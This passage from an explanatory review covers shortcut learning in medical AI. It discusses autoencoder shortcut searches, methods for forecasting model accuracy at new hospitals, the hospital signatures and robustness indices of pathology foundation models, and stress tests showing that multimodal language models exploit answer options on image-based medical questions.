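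In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues trained autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. The embeddings came from two foundation models, the medical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. On tasks such as recognising which organs were visible, ten components kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUROC and 82.4% of DINOv3's.

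These percentages overstate how much the ten components preserve, because guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, would already keep about 55%. The full embeddings had AUROCs of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3, so the ten components gave about 0.80 and 0.75. They therefore kept 73% of BiomedParse's advantage over guessing and 61% of DINOv3's. A shortcut could lie in the information that the ten components leave out.

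A language model wrote descriptions of 100 components from each foundation model, and these were fairly reliable. When a separate run of the same language model had to choose the right description from five, it did so for 83 of the DINOv3 components and 70 of the BiomedParse ones. However, no doctor checked the descriptions, the scans showed only normal anatomy, and the study did not search for shortcuts.

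Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on chest X-rays in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays, half with both a collapsed lung and a chest drain and half with neither, so the drain perfectly predicted a collapsed lung. They tested it on patients with every combination of the two. In the group where it did worst, it was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

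An autoencoder split the embeddings into 12,288 components, and the researchers kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. A language model then rated how likely each component was to be a shortcut, from 0 to 10, without seeing any labels for drains. The 38 components that scored at least 8 included ones representing drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the borders of the image. Training the classifier to rely less on these components raised its worst-group accuracy to about the level of balanced training, which suggests that they carried the shortcut.

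However, the instructions told the language model to look for medical equipment, so the search was not blind. The leads, text and borders are better evidence that the method can find unplanned candidates, though the study did not separately test whether the classifier used each one. The accuracy figures are also rough because each group had only 25 test patients.

Other researchers want to trace a shortcut to the parts of a network that compute it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers said they knew of no earlier report of this for a vision transformer (a common type of image network) used in medicine.

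### Products in use

None of these searches has found an unknown shortcut and traced failures in clinical use to it. The skin audit comes closest, because it found unreported features in two apps that consumers could already download, but it did not show that those features had caused a wrong result for any user. The COVID-19 models, the radiology notes model and the drain classifier were research models. The skin-marking study tested a product on the market, but its researchers already suspected the ink.

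Part of the reason is that Expected Gradients, the generators in the skin audit and sparse autoencoders all need access to the model's internals, which companies seldom share. SHAP needs only the model's scores, so a hospital could use it if the product accepts altered images. A doctor with enough time can read through the errors without special access, using only the product's results and the confirmed diagnoses.

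## Forecasting accuracy at a new hospital

Once developers know that a model uses a feature, the simplest forecast requires only the model's accuracy on cases with and without that feature, and how common the feature is at the new hospital.

### Reweighting by feature group

The forecast sensitivity is the sensitivity in each feature group, weighted by that group's share of the patients with the disease at the new site:

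new sensitivity = (sensitivity in group 1 × share in group 1) + (sensitivity in group 2 × share in group 2) + …

Suppose a detector finds 95% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest drain and 60% in patients without one. At the training hospital, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, so overall sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88. In an emergency department where only 10% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, the forecast sensitivity is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.635.

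Forecasting specificity works the same way, but uses shares among patients without the disease. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If the forecast specificity is 95% and 100 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, the detector will flag about 64 of them and 45 patients without one, so 59% of its flags will be right. If only 20 of the 1,000 have a collapsed lung, it will flag about 13 of them and 49 patients without one, so 21% will be right.

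The overall AUROC also compares patients from different groups, so developers can't forecast it by averaging the groups' AUROCs. Instead, they reweight individual patients. In the example, each training patient with a collapsed lung and a drain counts as 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 patients, and each one with a collapsed lung but no drain counts as 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 patients. After weighting the patients without a collapsed lung in the same way, developers can recalculate any measure.

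The forecast of 63.5% assumes that sensitivity within each group stays the same at the new site, which may well be false here. At the training hospital, many patients without a drain may have had a collapse too small to need one. In the emergency department, nearly everyone arrives without a drain, including patients with large collapses, which are easier to detect. The forecast would then be too low, and developers should also split the groups by collapse size. The assumption also fails if a new scanner changes how the lungs look, or if the two sites label borderline films differently.

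The forecast also depends most on the group that was rarest in training. If the test set had 100 collapsed lungs, the 60% figure comes from only 20 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The forecast for the emergency department could be anywhere from 44% to 80%, even if the assumption holds.

### Matching another hospital's summary table

A hospital that cannot share patient records can often share a table of how common each characteristic is among patients with and without the outcome. In *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023) searched for patient weights that made the training data match such a table, then calculated the model's accuracy on the weighted patients.

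They tested this on five US databases of people treated for major depression, using models that predicted five outcomes, such as fractures and seizures, over the following year. For most models that used age, sex and 84 items of medical history, the forecast AUROC was closer to the actual external AUROC than the internal AUROC was. For models that used only age and sex, the forecast was sometimes less accurate than the internal AUROC. In some of these cases, the software gave no forecast for the larger model because the populations overlapped too little, which suggests that the populations differed in ways that age and sex did not capture.

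Overlap matters because weighting cannot make up for missing patients. In one of the databases, 0.7% of patients were 65 or older, and in another 97.2% were. A forecast from the first to the second would depend heavily on a small and probably unusual group of older patients.

*Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, a later and larger test, found that 95% of the AUROC forecasts were within 0.03 of the true value. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the method suits models that take a list of diagnoses as input, because the table can then cover every feature the model could use. For an image model, someone must first label the features. *Mandoline*, by Chen, Goel and colleagues, lets users write rough rules for sorting cases into groups and allows for errors in those rules. Its estimates were up to three times as accurate as those of standard methods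 on language and image tasks, but their accuracy depends on how good the rules are.

### Forecasting without data from the new hospital

Sometimes developers have neither a list of features nor any information about the next hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a forecast that uses the training data alone:

forecast AUROC = AUROC on the training source − AUROC of a model trained on shuffled inputs + 0.5

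The software shuffles an X-ray by moving every pixel to a random position, with a new order each time the image is used in training. For a heart tracing (ECG), it shuffles the points in time, and for text, it shuffles the words and the letters within them. No doctor could read any of the results. The shuffled X-ray keeps only its mix of light and dark pixels, which depends partly on the scanner and its settings. If a new model trained on shuffled images scores above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, the researchers treat the difference as the part of the original model's accuracy that comes from shortcuts, and subtract it.

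They compared the forecasts with results on outside data for X-rays, CT scans, ECGs, lung sounds and hospital discharge summaries. Some forecasts in the table differ by 0.01 from the sum of the other columns because of rounding.

| Training data | Outside data | AUROC at source | AUROC when shuffled | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
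| Chest X-rays, Boston | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Chest X-rays, Boston and Stanford | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Chest X-rays, Boston and NIH | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, public collection | Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
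| CT scans for lung disease, Toronto | Radiotherapy scans, Toronto | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs, public collection | Nizhny Novgorod | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds, public collection | Jordan | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, Boston | Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Ong Ly and colleagues report that the forecasts came within 4% of the observed AUROC on average, but some overestimates and underestimates offset each other in that average. The mean absolute error across the eleven rows is about 0.05, compared with 0.17 when the AUROC at the source is used as the forecast.

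Assuming that a model will match its source figure is a weak baseline, since everyone expects some loss. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of intensive care models, found that the AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data. Subtracting the midpoint, 0.075, from every source figure in the table would give an average error of 0.11, which is worse than the shuffling method's. Forecasting 0.70 for every row would give an error of 0.06, almost as good as the method, but nobody could have known in advance to choose 0.70. Without the ECG row, the method's error is about half that of the constant forecast. The table has only eleven comparisons, and they overlap, so the evidence is limited.

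The best evidence for the method comes from combining datasets. When the researchers added NIH films to the Boston ones, the forecast AUROC for an outside hospital fell from 0.73 to 0.67, and the observed AUROC at Stanford fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The drop fits the earlier finding that a network trained on films from two hospitals can learn to tell the hospitals apart and use their different disease rates.

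### When the shuffling forecast fails

The forecast AUROC for the ECG model was 0.18 too low. The method assumes that whatever survives shuffling will be useless elsewhere. To test this, the researchers ran the models trained on shuffled data on shuffled outside data. The average AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing, but the ECG model scored 0.60, so some of what it had learned did carry over. A likely reason is that one of the two diagnoses was thickened heart muscle, which often produces taller waves, and shuffling an ECG preserves the height of every point. Adding the 0.10 by which the ECG model beat guessing would raise the forecast to only 0.62, the bottom of the confidence interval for the observed figure (0.62 to 0.79, from 157 patients).

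The rest of the error may come from the subtraction. The shuffled model is a separate model, so its accuracy shows which shortcuts exist in the data, not which ones the original model uses. For example, a shuffled model could detect metal hips from the brightness of the metal, but the original would probably recognise the hip's shape and work at any hospital.

The uncorrected AUROC was the better forecast for the models trained at Stanford, because the method subtracted 0.07 when the actual losses were 0.02 and 0.03. The corrected and uncorrected figures were equally far off for the combined Boston and Stanford model. The method gives the same forecast for every outside hospital, so it could not have predicted that the Boston model would do better on NIH films than on Stanford ones.

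Forecasts can also be too high when a shortcut depends on shape, such as lettering, because it may hardly change the mix of pixels and the shuffled model would then miss it. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest hiding the medical signal in other ways, such as masking the lungs for a pneumonia model, and then applying the same formula. The shuffling forecast works best as an early warning about a training set, and it cannot replace reweighting once developers know the features and the hospital.

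### Finding out which parts of the data have changed

Reweighting corrects for a change in how common a feature is, but not for a change in what the disease looks like within a group. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed a test to distinguish these changes using a small sample from the new site. It starts from a causal diagram like the one for pneumonia films:

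1. Choose one item in the diagram, such as the diagnosis, and find the items with arrows into it, such as age and sex.
2. Train a small classifier to tell the two sites apart from age and sex alone, and use it to weight the patients so that the sites match on both.
3. Compare the diagnoses at the two sites after weighting, on many random resamples of the data.
4. If they still differ, the site affects the diagnosis directly, and not only through age and sex.
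5. Repeat for every other item.

Statisticians call this a conditional independence test because it checks whether an item is independent of the site once its causes are held fixed. In trials on random splits of a single dataset, the test gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended. It also detected changes the researchers introduced on purpose.

The first model tested sorts skin photographs into 27 categories. It came from a US telemedicine service, and the new data were 1,843 cases from Colombia. The model was counted as correct if the right condition was among its top three guesses. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US and 12.86 in Colombia.

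Everything tested differed between the US and Colombian data except the balance of the sexes. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US. Three of the 27 categories differed in frequency even after weighting for age and sex. The images also differed among patients with the same condition, age and sex. Among older women with one kind of harmless growth, for example, the typical case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia. Reweighting by age would therefore not have given a reliable forecast.

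The second model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on 80% of the 17,641 patients from a Boston hospital's general units, then tested it on 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. The two groups differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. After controlling for these differences, laboratory results, vital signs and length of stay showed no significant difference. Reweighting might work here in principle, but it would have to account for other illnesses and treatments as well as age and sex.

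Schrouff and colleagues call such shifts compound, and both cases show that assuming a simpler shift is dangerous. When they adjusted the intensive care model to treat age groups more equally in the general units, the accuracy gap there fell from 7 to 0.8 percentage points, but the gap in the cardiac units rose to 11.4 points.

The test can miss a real change when the sample is small, and because it compares averages, it can miss other kinds of difference. It also relies on the diagram being right. In the intensive care data, the reason for admission probably affected everything else, but the researchers could not include it because it was not recorded in the data they used.

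### Estimates from unlabelled local data

A hospital usually has thousands of its own images long before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses. Several methods estimate accuracy from the model's scores on these images. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) extends these methods to sensitivity and positive predictive value.

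Their most successful version estimates positive predictive value from the share of flagged films that score above a threshold. Suppose 80% of the films a model flags at the training hospital show the disease, and 80% of the flagged films score above 0.7, so 0.7 becomes the threshold. At the new hospital, the model flags 200 of 1,000 films, and 65% of those score above 0.7. The estimated positive predictive value is therefore 65%, or 130 correct flags. If the same procedure estimates that 95% of the 800 unflagged films are free of disease, the model has missed an estimated 40 cases, and its estimated sensitivity is 130/170, or 76%.

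The researchers tested several methods on chest X-rays from three public datasets. Estimates of overall accuracy were off by an average of less than 0.01 on new X-rays from the training source, and by about 0.05 on X-rays from other sources.

They then planted a shortcut by adding two white bars to training films so that the bars matched the diagnosis 80% of the time, and weakened the match in the test films. The estimates fell, but by less than the model's real performance. When they changed how common the disease was, every method produced large errors. A hospital can therefore use the estimates to detect that a learned shortcut has stopped working, although they understate the drop in performance. The estimates are not reliable where the disease is much more or less common than at the training hospital.

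Shortcuts also distort accuracy estimates based on how often different models agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement tracked accuracy on new data almost perfectly when there was no shortcut, but was too high when there was one. Models that share a shortcut can agree on the same wrong answer.

Ranking models may be easier than estimating how accurate each will be. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at new hospitals without diagnoses from those hospitals. In the best case, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which means only one adjacent pair was swapped. But the best of the six models may still be too inaccurate to use.

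A small number of confirmed local diagnoses can be more useful than any of these methods. With 100 confirmed collapsed lungs, a hospital could measure a sensitivity of 63.5% to within about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the 88% at the training hospital. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes a way to combine a few confirmed cases with many unconfirmed ones, but both must come from the same population. A hospital that confirms only its difficult cases would not meet this requirement.

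El-Hay, Ong Ly, Flühmann and their colleagues all ran their tests on existing data. A stricter test would be to record a forecast, with its range and the feature counts behind it, before a local trial begins.

### Groups hidden by the average

Even a correct forecast of average accuracy can lead a hospital to choose the wrong model for many of its patients. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B at the training hospital, and both then read 100 films at a new one. On 70 of the films, A is right 50 times and B 55 times. On the other 30, A is right every time and B 15 times. A is more accurate overall, with 80 correct readings to B's 70, but B is more accurate on the group of 70 films.

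In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups with a method called OODSelect. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four datasets to tell films with an abnormality from those without, then tested them on 71,433 films from a fifth. Models that did better on the first four datasets usually did better on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship).

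OODSelect records which models classified each new film correctly and gives every film a weight between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights to select a set number of films on which the models' accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with their accuracy at the source. With 55,000 films selected, about three-quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.46, so models that were more accurate at the source tended to be less accurate on those films.

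MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. The paper's evidence is weaker, because its percentages are the sizes of the largest selections in which the correlation was below −0.3. Such a correlation is a tendency across many models and does not mean that the best model came last. The 6% comes from sketches of objects, and the range for the medical datasets was 25 to 75%.

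These percentages come from a search for the worst selection of films, so they are closer to upper limits than to typical values. The researchers selected films using one set of models and calculated the correlation with others. The result held even when the two sets had different designs, so it is not specific to the models used in the search. Random selections of films kept the strong positive correlation.

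However, the researchers did not test the selection on new films, so nobody knows how well it would identify the affected patients in advance. The selected chest films differed only modestly from the rest on recorded features. One category of disease in the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of them and 61% of all films. Also, for one of the two hospitals in a dataset of tumour slides, the correlation was negative only when calculated from the models' accuracies. When the researchers used the models' ranks instead, which limits the influence of extreme models, the correlation was weakly positive for most of the larger selections.

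Wrong labels could explain part of the effect, because better models disagree with wrong labels more often. The 7,500 chest films that models most often got wrong had a correlation of −0.44 without any search. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that wrong labels in training data can turn the correlation negative when a shortcut is present. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Salaudeen and colleagues found near-zero correlations for the hardest cases in most of their other comparisons.

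OODSelect is a research tool that needs hundreds or thousands of models, so a hospital would not run it on a product. But a hospital can apply the reweighting formula separately to untreated patients, older patients or those with a particular disease, and compare products on the groups that matter most. For example, it would judge the collapsed-lung detector by its 60% sensitivity in patients without a drain rather than by its overall average.

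## Checking a foundation model before building a medical product on it

Many medical products now start from a foundation model, a large model that another organisation trained on broad data. The product's developer fits it to one task by adding a small classifier or a set of written instructions. This saves data and money, but the developer did not choose the training data and often cannot see it. Most leading pathology models were trained on private slide collections from one institution or a few health systems (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026). Outsiders cannot trace how each group of patients entered such a collection, so they cannot use that information to start a list of features they suspect the model relies on.

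A flaw in a foundation model can also pass into every product built on it, so two competing products may fail at the same hospital for the same reason.

The checks a developer can run depend on what the supplier reveals. Many pathology models output embeddings, which developers can examine directly. General-purpose language and image models often return only an answer, so developers have to change the input and see how the answer changes.

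### The hospital's signature on a slide

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned. A pathology foundation model turns small square patches of the scanned slide into embeddings. It usually learns without diagnoses, by a method that captures whatever makes images differ. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in their own ways, so images also differ by hospital.

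De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten public models represent the hospital a patch came from. They used 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. Logistic regression on the embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, but the type of cancer with only 69% to 83% accuracy, although some patches may not contain enough information to identify the cancer.

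Probe results like these do not show that a product would use information about the hospital, so the researchers also looked at which patches a model treats as similar.

### The robustness index

For each patch, de Jong and colleagues found the 50 other patches with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. They then added up the matches over all patches:

robustness index = neighbours with the same type of cancer / neighbours from the same hospital

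Suppose there are two patches with five neighbours each, and the ten neighbours divide as follows:

| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of cancer | 4 | 2 |
| Other type of cancer | 3 | 1 |

Six neighbours share the type of cancer and seven share the hospital, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. A value below 1 means the embeddings depend more on the hospital than on the type of cancer.

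Only one of the ten models scored above 1. The table shows six of the ten, with the accuracy of the logistic regression on each model's embeddings. The accuracy figures for the two Virchow models come from a shortened embedding.

| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy for type of cancer | Accuracy for hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 79% | 96% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 73% | 93% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75% | 96% |
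| UNI | 0.88 | 71% | 96% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 83% | 99% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83% | 99% |

Phikon-v2 had the lowest index of the six but was the most accurate at identifying the cancer, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked it. De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of this accuracy depends on recognising the hospital and would be lost at a new one.

A high index is not enough either, because the index is meaningful only alongside a measure of accuracy. Two patches drawn at random from these 2,000 have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a hospital. An embedding made of random numbers would therefore score about 1, better than nine of the ten models, even though it would be useless for diagnosis.

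The researchers also traced errors to the hospital that supplied the patch. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, and examined the patches it got wrong. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the embeddings contained no information about the hospital, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

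A logistic regression could in principle avoid this problem by giving little weight to the numbers that represent the hospital. But it also tended to misclassify the patches on which the neighbour method had made hospital-related errors. Part of this overlap may occur simply because some patches are hard for any classifier.

### PathoROB and its different index

Much of the same team then introduced a larger public benchmark, PathoROB, in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Communications published in June 2026. The benchmark covers 28 biological classes, such as tumour and normal tissue, from 34 medical centres. It contains around 100,000 patches, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build it. Simple classifiers could identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy from the embeddings of the 20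 models tested.

PathoROB uses the same name for a different formula. It ignores neighbours that match on both class and hospital, or on neither, and counts only those that match on one:

PathoROB index = same class, other hospital / (same class, other hospital + other class, same hospital)

In the example above, this gives 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. PathoROB scores always lie between 0 and 1, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from the 2025 paper. However, the older index exceeds 1 exactly when the PathoROB index exceeds 0.5. The new formula separates models more clearly, because neighbours that match on both counts, such as patches from the same slide, pull the older ratio towards 1.

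*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a preprint describing a benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692.

Most PathoROB scores are averages over three sets of slides, which can hide a severe weakness on one set. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores for each set. Phikon-v2 scored 0.62 on slides from TCGA, 0.77 on oesophageal slides and 0.02 on Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals. The Camelyon score means that, among neighbours that shared either a patch's hospital or its diagnosis but not both, 98% shared the hospital and 2% shared the diagnosis. UNI2-h scored higher on all three sets (0.80, 0.92 and 0.54), but it too was weakest on Camelyon. A developer should check the score on the set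 that most resembles the planned product.

Filiot and colleagues also found a likely source of the signature in Camelyon. In a plot of Phikon-v2's embeddings, those from three hospitals with the same scanner model formed a single cluster, while those from the other two hospitals, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters. The embeddings here seem to reflect the scanner more than the hospital, so the model's performance could change if a hospital replaced its scanner.

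### Does the index predict errors?

PathoROB also tests the predictions of models built on the embeddings. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), the journal version, reports that weak robustness can cause major diagnostic errors in these models, and that starting from a more robust foundation model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. BIFOLD describes a model that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and then confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

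The index therefore helps rule out weak models, but it cannot predict a particular product's error rate. Filiot and colleagues call it a useful proxy that does not directly measure how much a distribution shift affects performance on a task such as predicting survival.

One reason is that errors also depend on the data used to train the product's own classifier. As with the pneumonia networks tested in Indiana, the hospital's signature does the most harm when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in that data. The two are often correlated in TCGA, where each site code stands for one institution's cases of one cancer.

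Developers can measure this risk directly by training two classifiers on the foundation model's embeddings of tissue patches. For the first, every hospital supplies equal shares of tumour and normal tissue. The second uses the same number of patches, but most of the tumours come from one hospital. Developers then test both classifiers on new patches in which the link between hospital and tumour is reversed. If the second classifier does much worse, the foundation model makes it easy to use the hospital as a shortcut, and the product will need balanced training data. If the two do equally well, the hospital signature matters less for this task, regardless of the model's index.

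The index can also miss a shift in scores. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* cites a controlled study that scanned the same slides on different scanners. The AUROC stayed largely stable, but the predicted probabilities shifted with the scanner, which could move patients across a treatment threshold. Google's mammography system had the same problem in London.

Rankings of models may be more dependable than their scores. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes an alternative measure and applies it to 20 models on three benchmarks. The rankings were similar on all three, with a correlation of about 0.90. A developer can therefore use published rankings to make a shortlist, then test those models on local slides.

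### Repairing a model by fine-tuning

Earlier fixes did not change the foundation model itself. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of every slide to a common standard, and batch correction adjusts the embeddings to remove differences between hospitals. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Kömen and colleagues found that even using both methods together could not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

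In 2026, two groups instead fine-tuned the models, which means training them a little further. Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, did this for ten models and released two of the results. As of September 2026, their paper did not describe the training method, so other developers could not apply it to their own models. The second group published its code and called its method SPECTRA. It relies on a public set of tissue slides that researchers in Japan prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven scanners, so that the same spot of tissue appears in 91 versions. SPECTRA works as follows:

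1. Pick two versions, for example one stain on two different scanners, and 900 spots of tissue.
2. Take a patch from the first version and compare its embedding with those of all 900 patches in the second.
3. Adjust the model so that the patch showing the same spot becomes more similar and the other 899 become less similar.
4. Repeat for the other patches and for other pairs of versions.

All 900 candidates come from the same scanner and stain, so the model has to use the tissue to find the match. The training changes only a set of added parameters, equivalent to less than 5% of the model, and the best results came within the first 200 steps.

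Both methods raised the average PathoROB index of every model they were applied to.

| Model | Original | After Waiv's fine-tuning | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | – |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.60 | – | 0.89 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | – |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| AquaViT | 0.79 | 0.88 | – |
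| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H0-mini | 0.81 | 0.87 | – |
| Virchow | 0.82 | – | 0.89 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |

After fine-tuning, the average for Waiv's ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87, but fine-tuning does not fix every model. Phikon improved least in absolute terms among the weak models, and on the Camelyon slides it rose only from 0.01 to 0.24.

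The SPECTRA figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the PathoROB index to decide which version of each model to keep. In more independent tests, the average AUROC over 38 whole-slide tasks rose for all seven models after SPECTRA, by 0.009 to 0.038. Waiv's models improved from an average of 54.9 to 56.6 points on a similar set of 63 tasks. The Waiv paper's abstract reports a 43% performance gain, but this matches the average improvement in the models' combined rank on three benchmarks, and their scores changed much less.

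On one set of TCGA images, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons after SPECTRA, by an average of 5 points. The models may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their scores, or they may have lost real information about the tissue. The experiments don't show which. Predicted probabilities also became less accurate on average for four of the seven models, even though the index rose for all of them.

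Neither study measured diagnostic accuracy in patients. A developer who switches to a repaired model also has to retrain the product's classifier and reset its threshold, because both were fitted to the original model's embeddings.

Developers can also vary the staining in their own training data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. The foundation models were fairly robust to these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. Developers can add such slides without access to the foundation model's internals, and a laboratory can produce them by staining spare sections in different ways.

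### When only the answers are visible

A company that builds on a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 usually sends it text and images and gets only text back. Without the model's embeddings, the company cannot compute a robustness index, but it can change one part of the input and compare the answers, as in the masking and paired-image tests.

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran a series of such stress tests in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). Nature Medicine published the study in June 2026, and its final figures may differ from those in the preprint. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Each question briefly describes a case and includes one or more images, such as a scan or a skin photograph.

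The researchers first removed the images, then repeated the test on 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed the image was necessary. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | NEJM, with / without image | JAMA, with / without image | 175 questions that need the image, with / without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% / 68% | 87% / 83% | 66% / 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 65% | 85% / 75% | 67% / 37% |
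| OpenAI o3 | 81% / 67% | 85% / 83% | 62% / 38% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 76% / 66% | 80% / 78% | 59% / 34% |
| GPT-4o | 67% / 37% | 70% / 69% | 46% / 3% |

A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly with and without images. GPT-4o mostly refused to answer when the image was missing, which may be the safest behaviour even though its 3% looks like the worst result in the table. The newer models answered anyway. If an image fails to upload, a product should report the problem when it receives a question, but a model that does this gets a lower accuracy score.

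### Why a model may keep its answer without the image

GPT-5 lost only 4 points on the JAMA questions when the images were removed. The model may make little use of images and guess from the text, or the questions may be a poor test of image reading because the text already gives the answer. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks found that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text alone, so the small drop reflects the questions more than the model.

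Both explanations can hold for a single question. Suppose the text describes a patient with a fever and a productive cough, and the correct answer is pneumonia. The text alone makes pneumonia likely, so the question is a poor test of image reading. A model that answers "pneumonia" without the X-ray may also not use the X-ray when it is provided. It would then wrongly diagnose pneumonia in a patient with the same symptoms but clear lungs.

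The 175 selected questions should have ruled out the second explanation, since many are little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Yet four models scored 34% to 38% without the image. The models may have memorised some questions, which are available online, or worked out the answer from the options. For example, writers of exam questions often choose wrong options that resemble the right one, which makes the right one easier to guess.

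To investigate this, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Wrong options replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 66% |
| 1 | 33% | 70% |
| 2 | 29% | 74% |
| 3 | 24% | 86% |
| 4 | 20% | 91% |

Without the image, accuracy fell exactly to chance, although the right answer was still among the options. GPT-5 had therefore relied on the original set of options, either for hints or to recognize a question it had seen. With the image, accuracy rose because unrelated options are easy to rule out from the picture. The 71-point gap in the last row is good evidence that the model does use images. It can also use the answer options as a shortcut, and the ordinary benchmark score reflects both.

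Shuffling the order of the answer options gave weaker evidence. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 38% to 32% and o3's from 38% to 31%, while o4-mini's did not change. The researchers take the drops as a sign that models rely on the position of the answer. But GPT-5's drop amounts to 10 questions out of 175, and the same shuffle raised its score with the image by 8 questions, so much of this could be chance.

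When the models had no image, replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised the accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini by 5 to 9 points, although a cautious model should have chosen "Unknown". These models seem to have ruled it out as implausible, which left fewer options to choose from. The instruction to reply only with an option may have made them less likely to say that the image was missing.

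### Swapping the image

Swapping the image avoids much of this ambiguity. For 40 questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that made a different option correct and left the text unchanged. A model that answers from the text or from memory will give the same answer as before, which is now wrong.

| Model | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 48% |
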